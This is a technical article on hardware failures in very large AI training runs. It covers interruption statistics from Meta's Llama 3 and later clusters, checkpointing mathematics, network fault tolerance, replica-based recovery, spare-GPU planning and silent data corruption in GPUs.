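# Hardware failures, checkpointing and silent data corruption in very large AI training runs

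## Why one fault can stop a whole run, and how often it happens

Training a large language model means adjusting its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until it predicts its training text well. A single processor would take far too long, so companies split the work across thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and connect them with a fast network. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on 16,384 GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta cluster in Ohio with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, with about a million planned.

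When one GPU fails in a training run that uses ten thousand, the whole run usually stops until a person or program replaces the GPU and restarts the job. This is because of how the GPUs share the work. A web company with ten thousand servers can lose one and keep running with the remaining capacity.

### How a training step ties the GPUs together

Llama 3 405B did not fit into the memory of one GPU, so Meta split each layer's matrices across the eight GPUs of a server and divided the layers among sixteen such servers. Those 128 GPUs held one full copy of the model, called a replica. Meta ran 128 replicas side by side, each on its own share of the data, which used all 16,384 GPUs in the cluster (8 × 16 × 128).

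A training step begins when every replica reads its part of a batch of text, which in Meta's main setup was 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The replica predicts each next token, measures its error, and works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which is how a slight change in each weight would change the error. Different text gives different gradients, so the GPUs add up their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, and all receive the same sum. Each GPU applies that sum to its weights, so the copies of the model stay identical and the next step can start. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step took about 20 seconds in Meta's later experiments, the largest of which used some 98,000 GPUs.

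In synchronous training, no GPU can begin the next step until every GPU has contributed to the gradient sum, so the whole job runs only as fast as its slowest GPU. During the Llama 3 run, Meta found that a single straggler, a GPU that still worked but worked slowly, could slow down thousands of others. If a GPU fails completely, the others wait for its contribution until a timer ends the job.

The remaining GPUs also cannot simply drop the failed one and continue. As Salpekar and colleagues explain, the software that moves gradients between GPUs typically fixes its list of participants when the job starts. Every GPU therefore has to rebuild its connections and return to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the run needs to resume. An interruption is any event that stops a job or part of it in this way, whether the cause is hardware, software or maintenance.

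### Why more GPUs mean less time between interruptions

Suppose each GPU fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that one GPU survives for t hours is e^(−λt). The chance that all N survive is that probability raised to the power N, or e^(−Nλt), so the group behaves like a single GPU that fails N times as often. The average time between failures is 1/(Nλ), so doubling the number of GPUs halves it.

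GPU-hours per interruption is a measure that does not depend on the size of the cluster. It is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran, divided by the number of interruptions. At 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a single GPU would run for 5.7 years on average before an interruption, a thousand GPUs for 50 hours, and ten thousand GPUs for five hours.

The proportion is only a first approximation, because faults are not independent. One bad switch can cut off many GPUs at once, and a faulty server may stop the same job several times before anyone removes it. A bug in the training code can also stop a job of any size. The approximation is still good enough for comparing runs that differ in size by a factor of two or ten.

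### The Llama 3 record and its successor

Meta published a full count of interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 405B's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. The job ran on Nvidia H100 GPUs and stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for firmware upgrades or for changes to settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected, which is one every 3.1 hours on average, or one per 50,700 GPU-hours. Including the planned stops, there was one interruption per 45,600 GPU-hours.

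Automation handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene substantially by hand only three times in the 54 days. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, stayed above 90%. Even if interruptions caused all of the lost time, the average loss was less than 17 minutes per interruption.

Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, caused another 72. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance on single servers 32. Silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware gives a wrong result without raising an error, caused six.

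One percentage in Meta's table is wrong, and the error carried over into its total for GPU problems. Meta printed 30.1% beside the 148 faulty-GPU cases, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The count is more reliable, because the table's eighteen counts add up to exactly 419 while its percentages add up to only about 95. Meta attributed 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPU problems, which is the sum of the printed percentages for the six GPU categories. The counts give 268 out of 419, or 64.0%. Meta's figure of 78% for all hardware is harder to reproduce. GPU faults, other server parts and unplanned maintenance come to 77%, and including switches and cables would raise that to 85%, so Meta probably left the network out.

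A later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs was interrupted less often per GPU than Llama 3's. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one per 83,000 GPU-hours if each server had eight GPUs, as Meta's H100 machines do. The job still stopped about nine times a day, slightly more often than Llama 3's, because it was twice the size. But it lost less time per interruption. Effective training time was between 95% and 97%, which means each interruption lost five to eight minutes.

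The causes had changed too. In the table below, the shares for Llama 3 come from the counts, so they correct the misprint.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 405B, 16,384 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| PCIe device (drives and GPUs on the server's internal connection) | no such category | 122 (18.0%) |
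| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 (4.5%) | 8 (1.2%) |
| GPU system processor | 17 (4.1%) | no such category |
| Communication timeout | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Operating system fault or reboot | no such category | 77 (11.4%) |
| Silent data corruption (in the later job, with other numerical errors) | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
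| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| Everything else | 26 (6.2%) | 12 (1.8%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

Memory faults now rank first because faulty GPUs became much less common, going from one per 143,000 GPU-hours to one per 1.1 million. If the 2.3 a day covers the same events as the table, HBM faults also became modestly less common, going from one per 295,000 GPU-hours to one per 365,000. Salpekar and colleagues credit fixes for specific kinds of failure and a policy of quickly isolating GPUs that malfunction.

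Some of the fall may be due to relabelling. The new PCIe category includes GPUs that reported hardware errors, and Meta might have filed some of these under "faulty GPU" before. But even if all 122 PCIe cases were counted as faulty GPUs, the rate would be one per 329,000 GPU-hours, less than half the rate during Llama 3.

Communication timeouts, by contrast, became about three times as frequent per GPU-hour. A timeout occurs when an exchange between GPUs hangs, and engineers can learn little about the cause from the timeout alone. Meta had listed timeouts under "unknown" in the Llama 3 count.

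### Prometheus: racks of 72 GPUs

Meta lost much of that gain on Prometheus, at least for a time. The older H100 servers linked eight GPUs closely, whereas the new machines link 72 through NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, so that they act as one large accelerator in one rack or a pair of racks. This improves performance, but it also increases the number of GPUs that fail together.

*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives the failure rates that Meta uses for planning a rack of 36 trays with two GPUs each. A tray fails once in 20,000 hours on average, and a fault of the rack as a whole occurs once in 10,000 hours. Each rack therefore has 36/20,000 + 1/10,000 = 0.0019 failures per hour, or one about every 526 hours (22 days). This is one failure per 38,000 GPU-hours. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job,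 an eight-GPU server would run for more than a year between failures. Meta now keeps eight of the rack's 72 GPUs as spares, so that a failure need not take the rack out of use.

In the first phase of deployment, Meta's supercluster had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays The Register's account of Meta's figures. At that rate, a job using 8,000 GPUs would have stopped about every minute and a half.

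NVLink was one of the hardest parts to make reliable. The cluster has more than 600,000 of these connections, which are longer than those in the H100 servers, and a small loss of signal quality could put them into repeated recovery cycles. Meta began monitoring the connections continuously and running stress tests to find weak ones before a rack enters service. Within a year, Meta had cut interruptions by 99%.

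Lee and colleagues report about 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption during the runs that produced Muse Wonder, Meta's frontier model family, and more than 54,000 since then, after firmware fixes and other changes. Per GPU, Prometheus is roughly as reliable as the Llama 3 cluster was in 2024, and clearly less reliable than the 32,000-GPU job. Goodput, a measure similar to effective training time, was above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Lee and colleagues attribute lost goodput to slowdowns as well as full stops, so these figures are only loosely comparable with the earlier job's 95–97%.

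ServerNews reports "about 11" interruptions per 8,000 GPUs after the 99% cut. If that is a daily figure, it conflicts with Meta's figure of 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption. Running 8,000 GPUs for a day uses 192,000 GPU-hours, so Meta's figure implies about four interruptions a day, whereas eleven would mean one per 17,500 GPU-hours. The conversion between the two units is sound, since Meta's future targets of two interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs and 100,000 GPU-hours between interruptions agree with each other. The eleven may belong to an earlier date or a wider set of jobs than the Muse Wonder runs, but that is a guess. The 47,000 figure is safer to use because Meta published it directly and tied it to particular runs.

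### Network faults that no longer stop the job

Another way to reduce the number of interruptions is to keep the job running when a fault occurs. OpenAI and Microsoft have done this for faults in much of the network with the protocol MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection), which they developed with several chip makers and released in May 2026.

Before MRC, a broken link between a GPU's network card and the nearest switch ended the training job, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). A fault deeper in the network could also crash the job, or stall it for seconds while the switches calculated new routes. The older protocols typically sent each transfer along a single path so that its packets arrived in order, which left the transfer without another path if that one broke.

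*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes clusters whose network cards can each send 800 gigabits a second. The engineers split each card's capacity into four or eight smaller links, each connected to a separate parallel network, instead of running one 800-gigabit link to one switch. A GPU that loses one of eight links keeps seven eighths of its bandwidth. Each switch can also serve more of the smaller links, so two layers of switches can connect about 131,000 GPUs, while the conventional design needs three or four.

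MRC spreads the packets of every transfer over all these networks. The sending card typically holds a list of 128 to 256 paths and takes a different one for each packet. The packets can safely arrive out of order because each carries the memory address where its contents belong. If a packet goes missing, the card immediately stops using that path and resends the packet on another. Test packets later show whether the path works again.

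Packets can also be lost to congestion, and dropping a healthy path for that would be wasteful. An overloaded switch therefore removes a packet's contents and forwards only the header, and the receiver requests the packet again. Switches no longer look for routes, because the sender writes the whole path into the packet's address and each switch follows a fixed table. MRC can detect a failed path and route around it in a few tens of microseconds.

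Two production training jobs kept running through network link failures. During one very large pretraining job, links between switches dropped out and came back several times a minute with no measurable effect, and the operators stopped treating their repair as urgent. In a harder case, during a job on 50,000 GPUs, an optical transceiver (the part that turns electrical signals into light and back) glitched on a switch next to the GPUs and knocked out four links in quick succession. Three of the four affected machines were working on the job. Throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered fully, without a crash or the removal of any machine.

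In a job on 75,000 GPUs, four upper-layer switches needed a reboot. In one case that Araujo and colleagues show in detail, the switch stayed on but stopped forwarding packets, which affected about a quarter of the connections and lost some 580,000 packets. Throughput dipped briefly while the network cards stopped using the bad paths. The reboot itself had no effect on the job.

Araujo and colleagues compared MRC directly with RoCE, the standard protocol it extends, only on small test clusters. On one with 64 GPUs, they ran all-reduce and dropped packets at random. With 0.1% of packets lost, MRC kept nearly its full speed on large messages, while RoCE did poorly. At 1%, RoCE was close to unusable and MRC reached about a third of the intended throughput, enough to survive a short burst of losses but not to train on. In production, if the transceiver on a GPU's own network card fails, all of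 that card's links still go down together and its connections break. Araujo and colleagues call such events rare.

They do not say how many interruptions MRC has prevented, but Meta's two counts suggest an upper limit. Switches and cables caused 8.4% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run and 5.3% in the 32,000-GPU job. If every communication timeout was also a network fault, those shares rise to 10% and 14%. Even at 14%, a network that never stopped a job would still leave about six in seven of the interruptions.

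## Saving progress and recovering from a failure

A stopped job resumes from its last checkpoint, which holds the model's weights, the position in the training data and the optimizer state. The optimizer state consists of running averages, usually two for each weight, that the training algorithm uses to calculate how much to change that weight. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, puts the checkpoint of Llama 3 405B at 4,860 gigabytes, based on three numbers for each of 405 billion weights and four bytes per number.

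### How often to save

Training pauses while the GPUs save a checkpoint, so frequent checkpoints waste time. But after a failure the job has to repeat everything it did since the last checkpoint, so it loses more time when checkpoints are rare.

Let c be the time a save costs, t the interval between saves, and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share c/t of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so the job repeats t/2 of work on average, once in every M. The share of time lost is therefore

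L(t) = c/t + t/(2M)

As t grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises. The slope, −c/t² + 1/(2M), is zero at t = √(2cM), which is the best interval. The loss is then √(2c/M), half from saving and half from repeated work. Epoch AI derived this formula from scratch, then found that Young had published it in 1974.

Epoch AI used this formula to estimate the best interval between saves for Llama 3. Meta's storage could take in about 2 terabytes a second, so each save would take 2.43 seconds. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a run on 16,384 GPUs would be interrupted about every three hours. The best interval would then be 231 seconds, or about four minutes, and saving and redoing lost work would take up 2.1% of training time. These estimates are based on the size of the model and the speed of the storage, and Meta may have saved at other intervals.

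The formula works only if failures are much rarer than saves. Otherwise a job may fail several times before it reaches the next checkpoint. Epoch AI shows that completing an interval in that case takes M(e^(t/M) − 1) + c on average. For Llama 3 the correction is negligible. But a job that saved only once per mean time between failures would take 72% longer because of repeated work, compared with 50% under the simple formula.

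Both versions leave out the restart time, R, which runs from the failure until training moves again. Every failure costs R, so the full loss is

L(t) = c/t + t/(2M) + R/M

The new term does not depend on t, so the best interval stays the same, and saving more often cannot reduce the time lost to restarts. For Llama 3, this term was probably the largest of the three. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reloading the checkpoint would take about five minutes if each of the 128 replicas read its own copy from storage. Five minutes every three hours is 2.7% of the time, more than is lost to saving and repeated work combined.

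Restarts also matter more as clusters grow. Doubling the number of GPUs halves M, which doubles R/M but raises the other two terms by only 41% at the best interval. Quirk and colleagues plan Meta's clusters with a 50-millisecond pause for a save every 250 seconds, 60 seconds to detect a fault and six minutes to restart. With those figures, a failure leads to about two minutes of repeated work and seven minutes of detection and restarting. The pause is so short that the GPUs probably copy their state to nearby memory, and the slower write to storage happens in the background.

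### Where to keep the copy

Remote storage is the safest place for a checkpoint, since a copy there survives a fire or a power cut at the cluster, but it is also the slowest, because thousands of GPUs share its bandwidth. A server's own main memory or solid-state drive is much faster. A copy there is good enough when a GPU reports a memory error but the server keeps running, but it can't be reached if the whole server fails.

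Saving checkpoints in the memory of other GPUs avoids both problems. Epoch AI calculates that each GPU in the Llama 3 run had about 4 gigabytes of state to protect and 80 gigabytes of memory. Sending that state to four other GPUs over a 400-gigabit link would take 0.32 seconds. Reducing the save time c from 2.43 to 0.32 seconds shortens the best interval between checkpoints to 84 seconds and lowers the loss from saving and repeated work to 0.8%.

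The risk is that every GPU holding a given piece of state fails at once. Epoch AI's example is a 60-day run on 1,000 GPUs with two copies of everything, ten-second steps, and servers that each fail once in 8,000 hours. The chance that a server fails during a given step is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the chance that two particular servers both fail is the square of that. Multiplying by 500 pairs and 518,400 steps gives one unrecoverable loss in about 32,000 runs. Epoch AI reports a risk of one in 533, which is 60 times too high, apparently because of a unit error. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a power fault could destroy both copies if they are in the same rack. Jobs still need occasional saves to remote storage for large outages and planned maintenance.

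In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) compared the two methods for a job on 100,000 GPUs with two-second steps. If the job saves every 100 steps, a failure just before a save loses 99 steps, which is 198 seconds of work on every GPU, or 229 GPU-days. The average failure would lose half as much. If a spare server instead copies its state from a working GPU, the job loses at most one step (2.3 GPU-days) plus the 1.6 seconds it takes to move 80 gigabytes (1.85 GPU-days), for a total of about four GPU-days.

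Patel and Nishball report that most leading AI labs had adopted copying between GPUs by June 2024, while many smaller firms kept using ordinary checkpoints because they are simpler. Epoch AI knew of a demonstration only at Google. Both accounts may be right, since labs publish little about their training systems.

*FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) tested 142 combinations of training design, recovery method and failure pattern, and found that no method is best for every kind of training. With a standard all-reduce, saving to disk slowed training least, by 0.5%. Restoring from copies in another worker's memory was fastest, at about 17 milliseconds, but the overhead of in-memory copies ranged from 3.7% to 176%, depending on the training design. Just-in-time saving, in which a GPU saves only when it receives a warning, added no overhead until a failure and about 0.9 seconds then, but it doesn't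 work when a crash comes without warning.

The test used only eight V100 GPUs, each with at most 2.7 gigabytes of state. The V100 is two generations older than the H100, and the test's percentages are a poor guide to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. One finding probably carries over because it concerns the restart term. When the GPUs needed seconds to form a working group again, restoring the state in milliseconds rather than a second made little difference.

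### A full restart at 98,000 GPUs

The four GPU-days in Patel and Nishball's example include only copying and one repeated step. A ten-minute restart that left 100,000 GPUs idle would waste another 694 GPU-days. Salpekar and colleagues measured restart times of up to ten minutes for a job on about 98,000 GPUs.

An engineer or a tool first has to find the broken machine among all those waiting for it. Meta built a tool that collects a record of each GPU's communication every 5 to 20 seconds and traces which GPUs are waiting for which until it reaches the one that all the others are waiting for. The analysis takes less than five seconds even for jobs on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 faults into jobs of a few hundred GPUs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the rest, it produced a short list that included the right server.

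Next the job needs replacement hardware. In the simplest approach, it returns all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requests a new set, which can take up to five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs on standby removes most of that delay.

Then all the GPUs reconnect. Even with Meta's own faster version of Nvidia's communication software, this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, which is twelve times as long for six times as many GPUs. Starting the training program, checking the machines and loading the checkpoint also take time, but hardly more on a large cluster than on a small one.

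The first step after a restart was also slow, taking about 200 seconds compared with 20 for a normal step, because the software had to compile parts of its code and fetch the next batches of data. Salpekar and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat these experiments, so the individual times are uncertain, especially for the first step.

A training run on 100,000 GPUs is expected to fail every 18 minutes. If each restart takes ten minutes, eight remain for training, so effective training time is 8/18, or 44%. Repeating the work done since the last checkpoint would reduce it further. A job that saved every four minutes would repeat an average of two minutes of work per failure, leaving six minutes out of 18, or 33%.

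The 18-minute figure may be too pessimistic. It corresponds to one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours, but the same paper's job on 32,000 GPUs was interrupted once per 83,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes, and a ten-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues say the higher failure rate comes from production data but do not explain the difference.

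Checkpoints become almost useless when restarts take up nearly all the time. *SPARe* (2026) reports that, in such a setting, jobs relying on checkpoints alone completed only a few steps in the time that other methods needed to finish training. Those methods assigned the same work to several groups of GPUs, so one group could fail without stopping the job. They required two to three times the computation, which makes sense only when failures are extremely frequent.

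### Carrying on without the failed replica

Meta's training method FT-HSDP avoids most of that overhead by using the replicas a large job already has. If one replica fails, only that replica restarts, and the others go on training with a smaller batch.

In the full-scale test, Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,304 GPUs in four buildings into 12 replicas of 8,192. The GPUs within a replica depend on one another as tightly as in any synchronous job, but across replicas each GPU exchanges gradients only with the 11 others that hold the same part of the model. Removing a replica therefore means rebuilding many small groups rather than one group of 98,000.

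Meta had to write a new all-reduce so that the list of participants could change during a job. CPUs manage the list and handle errors, while the GPUs move the data. The new all-reduce ran at nearly the same speed as Nvidia's standard version.

Recovery then proceeds as follows:

1. The working replicas wait for the failed one until a 60-second timeout expires, which is three times the length of a normal step.
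2. In each working replica, a lead GPU asks the others whether they received the complete gradient sum. If all did, the replica updates its weights and moves on. If any did not, the replica discards its gradients and repeats the step.
3. The 11 working replicas continue. Meanwhile, the failed replica receives new GPUs, restarts and reconnects internally.
4. When it is ready, all replicas report which step they are about to train. Suppose the working ones are at step 100 and the repaired one stopped at step 96. It copies the weights and optimizer state as they stood after step 99 from a working replica.
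5. The working replicas compute their gradients for step 100 as usual, while the repaired one contributes a gradient of zero. All 12 receive the same sum and apply it to the same weights, so they are identical again and train step 101 together.

Step 5 works because a replica needs only the starting weights and the final sum to catch up, so it does not have to do the training itself. The copying can go on during training because the weights do not change until the end of a step. The repaired replica also resumes its own training data where it left off, so it neither skips nor repeats a batch.

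The job still saves to remote storage every 100 steps, about every 33 minutes, in case everything stops at once. An ordinary synchronous job that failed every 18 minutes could not rely on saves this far apart.

Using more replicas reduces the capacity lost per failure, but each replica must hold the whole model, so smaller replicas run short of memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

### What the tests showed

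Before any failure, the 98,000 GPUs ran as fast with FT-HSDP as without it. When Salpekar and colleagues killed one replica, the rest stalled for about three minutes and then continued at the same speed per GPU. When the replica rejoined, the job stalled for about another 100 seconds, partly because of the slow first step.

The researchers had expected the first stall to last about 90 seconds. A system that smooths out sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a software bug added another 45. They later fixed the bug and found a remedy for the power delay, but had not yet repeated the test.

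The paper estimates 80% effective training time, assuming three minutes of stall in total, which fits the expected times after both fixes. In each 18-minute cycle, all 12 replicas train for eight minutes and 11 of them train for seven, so effective training time is (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%. The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%. The measured stalls total nearly five minutes, which lowers the result to about 72%. Both the 80% and 72% figures are calculated from one short run, and nobody has measured effective training time over weeks of training. At one failure every 50 minutes, the same calculation with a three-minute stall gives 93%, compared with 80% for a full restart.

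Dropping replicas changes how much text the model learns from at each step, which could harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs, with models that used three billion weights at a time and trained on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest setting, they removed three replicas at once, twice in every 11,000 steps, for 4,000 steps each time. Progress fluctuated for a while, but the finished models did about as well as models trained without dropped replicas, at predicting text and on tests of coding, reasoning and mathematics. Scaling the weight updates by the square root of the share of working replicas smoothed out the fluctuations.

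These models were hundreds of times smaller than the multi-trillion-weight model in the large test. The pattern of failures also differed, since at full scale a replica would drop out about every 54 steps, though for a much shorter time. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not hold at full scale, but point out that labs routinely choose training settings on small models because almost none can afford repeated experiments at full size.

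Similar methods are already in production. Google's system automatically continues with fewer slices, or groups, of its TPU chips after a local failure, according to Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, as cited by Salpekar and colleagues. ServerNews reports that on Prometheus, a fault affects one copy of the model while the others repeat the step and continue.

### How many GPUs to keep in reserve

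A failed replica cannot rejoin the run until it has working GPUs. Patel and Nishball write that restarting a server often fixes it, but otherwise a technician needs at least several hours and sometimes days. Operators therefore keep spare machines switched on.

The number of spare servers can be small if any spare can replace any broken server. Epoch AI considers a million GPUs in 125,000 servers, with 20 failures an hour and a full day for each repair. On average 480 servers would be under repair, so a reserve slightly larger than that, about 0.4% of the cluster, would nearly always be enough.

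Prometheus keeps far more in reserve, with eight spares in each NVLink group of 72 GPUs, or 11% of its capacity. A GPU in another rack cannot replace a broken one, because it lacks the fast connection to the rest of the group. According to ServerNews, a failure still interrupts the work, but a spare in the same group makes recovery much faster.

Quirk and colleagues modelled this choice for a cluster of 1,024 racks. Without spares inside the racks, Meta would have to hold back 8.6% of the cluster as whole spare racks. With eight spares per rack, that falls to 1.4%, but the total reserve, including the in-rack spares, is larger. The share of GPU time spent on useful training is almost the same, at 68.8% without in-rack spares and 68.5% with them.

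The design with inside spares produces about 2% more useful output overall because idle GPUs use less power, which lets the other 64 draw more and run 3.4% faster. A separate simulation's results were within 1% of the model's, but it used the same assumptions about failures and repairs. Epoch AI suggests running low-priority jobs on the idle spares, but this would use some of the saved power that makes Meta's arrangement worthwhile.

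## Silent data corruption: wrong results without an error

All these recovery methods begin when a job stops or a machine reports a fault. In silent data corruption (SDC), a faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, the other GPUs use it in their calculations, and training continues.

### How a chip can compute wrongly unnoticed

GPU memory uses error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that usually let the memory correct one flipped bit and detect two. But these codes protect only stored data, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. If a damaged circuit multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong product with a valid code.

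*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 such GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Their ECC error counts, temperatures and clock speeds showed no sign of a defect. Many of the defects developed as the GPUs aged. Tests before deployment found only 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that sustained heavy computation slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

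A defective GPU may make errors only on certain inputs or only occasionally. One GPU miscalculated some multiplications only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When ByteDance reran the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs made the error every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million tries. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) describes a ByteDance GPU that trained a small model 50 times with identical settings and went wrong in one run. Lei, Zheng and colleagues traced the fault to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU occasionally returned nearly zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead.

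In another of their cases, a single bit flipped in a value stored in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, and ECC failed to correct it.

### One wrong number in one training step

GPUs do much of the arithmetic of training in bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for an exponent E and seven for a fraction F. The value is

±2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

The bfloat16 number nearest to 0.01 has an exponent field E = 120 and a fraction field F = 36. In binary, 120 is 01111000. If a fault flips the first bit of E, E becomes 248 and the number becomes 3.4 × 10³⁶. If it flips the last bit of F instead, F becomes 37 and the number grows by 0.6%. A simple check on size would catch the first error, but the second looks like ordinary rounding.

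Suppose the wrong number is a gradient on one GPU in a job with 128 replicas. All-reduce adds it to the 127 correct values, and every replica receives the same wrong sum. They all make the same wrong update, so comparing their weights afterwards does not reveal the error. The next checkpoint saves the wrong weights and the optimizer state, whose running averages remain affected by the wrong gradient for many steps. Restoring a checkpoint therefore removes the error only if the job saved that checkpoint before the error occurred.

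The 0.6% error changes the sum by roughly 0.005% if the replicas' gradients are similar. The enormous error would ruin the weight, but most training programs limit the size of an update with gradient clipping. They take the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, and if the result exceeds a limit, they shrink every gradient by the same factor.

Clipping a gradient value of 3.4 × 10³⁶ makes the job lose that step's work on all its GPUs. The value's square is too large for the 32-bit format in which programs usually sum the squares, so the gradient's overall size becomes infinite and the clipping factor becomes zero. Multiplying by this factor sets every gradient to zero. The optimizer still changes the weights, but only according to its old averages. Altenbernd and colleagues observed infinite gradient sizes of this kind in single-GPU experiments, and warn that in a large job one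 replica could cancel the work of thousands of GPUs.

### What operators have found

Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent data corruption would affect training every week or two (cited in Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*). Meta had six cases in 54 days of Llama 3 training, or one every nine days, which fits that estimate.

In Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions caused by silent data corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers. Automation handled most other hardware faults, but investigating these errors often required people and took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than 10⁷. Engineers identified the server that held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

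ByteDance has looked for SDC more systematically, with a system called AEGIS that checks calculations during training. Lei and colleagues report 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours.

| Training | GPU-hours | Detected cases | GPU-hours per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 21 million | 6 | 3.5 million |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | about 57 million | 37, including other numerical errors | 1.5 million |
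| ByteDance with AEGIS | 35 million | 18 | 1.9 million |

The total for Meta's second job is an estimate from its average interruption rate. All three rates count only detected cases. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents led to a visible failure in training, so without AEGIS the company might have counted one case per 12 million GPU-hours. Meta's figures cover only corruption that interrupted a job, so its true rates could be several times higher.

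Operators may also attribute some corruption to the wrong cause. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that produced an incorrect table of which data should go where. The program crashed a few lines later because two sizes no longer matched, and the error message pointed to correct code. In such cases, engineers usually suspect their software first and can spend days or weeks looking for a bug.

### When errors fade and when they last

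Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one. All healthy servers gave identical results down to the last bit, so any difference between a faulty server's results and a healthy one's came from corruption.

First, the researchers replaced each faulty server's results with a healthy server's after each block of calculations, so that errors could not build up. Three servers made no errors under these conditions. The worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. On some servers, the errors briefly spiked to an average of more than 100 times the correct values.

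Next, they let errors build up within each step but restored the correct weights afterward. Even on the worst server, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. If one of 128 replicas had such an error, the sum would be off by about 0.04%, or somewhat more where the replicas' gradients partly cancel out.

Finally, they let the servers train without correction. The weights drifted away from those on the healthy server, while the loss, the measure of prediction error, stayed nearly identical. Most servers drifted at a similar rate, however often they made errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that a small error is enough to lead training to different weights, which are usually about as good.

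They also fine-tuned a finished model with seven billion weights, training it further on narrower tasks. Most of the results were as good as on the healthy server, and the models' answers differed no more than they would after reshuffling the training data. On one question-answering task, however, the loss jumped on several servers. The model recovered when the jump came midway through training. On one server the jump came near the end, and the resulting model answered no questions correctly, compared with 91% for the healthy server's model.

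Real faults occur unpredictably, so other researchers inject artificial ones. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Flipping a fraction bit or the sign bit had no measurable effect on the result, whereas flipping some exponent bits did. Errors in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, mostly faded at once. Almost all the lasting damage came from errors in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

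The effect also depended on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model's loss was 4.30 both without faults and with faults in one step out of 1,000. The loss was 4.33 with faults in one step out of 100, 4.77 with faults in one out of 10, and 7.38 with faults in every step.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to the rule that forward errors fade. It occurs in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The model calculates a "query" and a "key" for every token and compares them. When the researchers corrupted queries or keys, the loss barely moved at first but ended up further off than after most other forward errors. Errors in many other parts of the model caused larger jumps that soon faded.

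Attention compares each query with the tokens' keys and converts the results into shares that add up to one, so even a wildly wrong query produces no abnormally large number that a later check could catch. It only makes the model attend to the wrong tokens, and training then updates the weights based on the resulting output.

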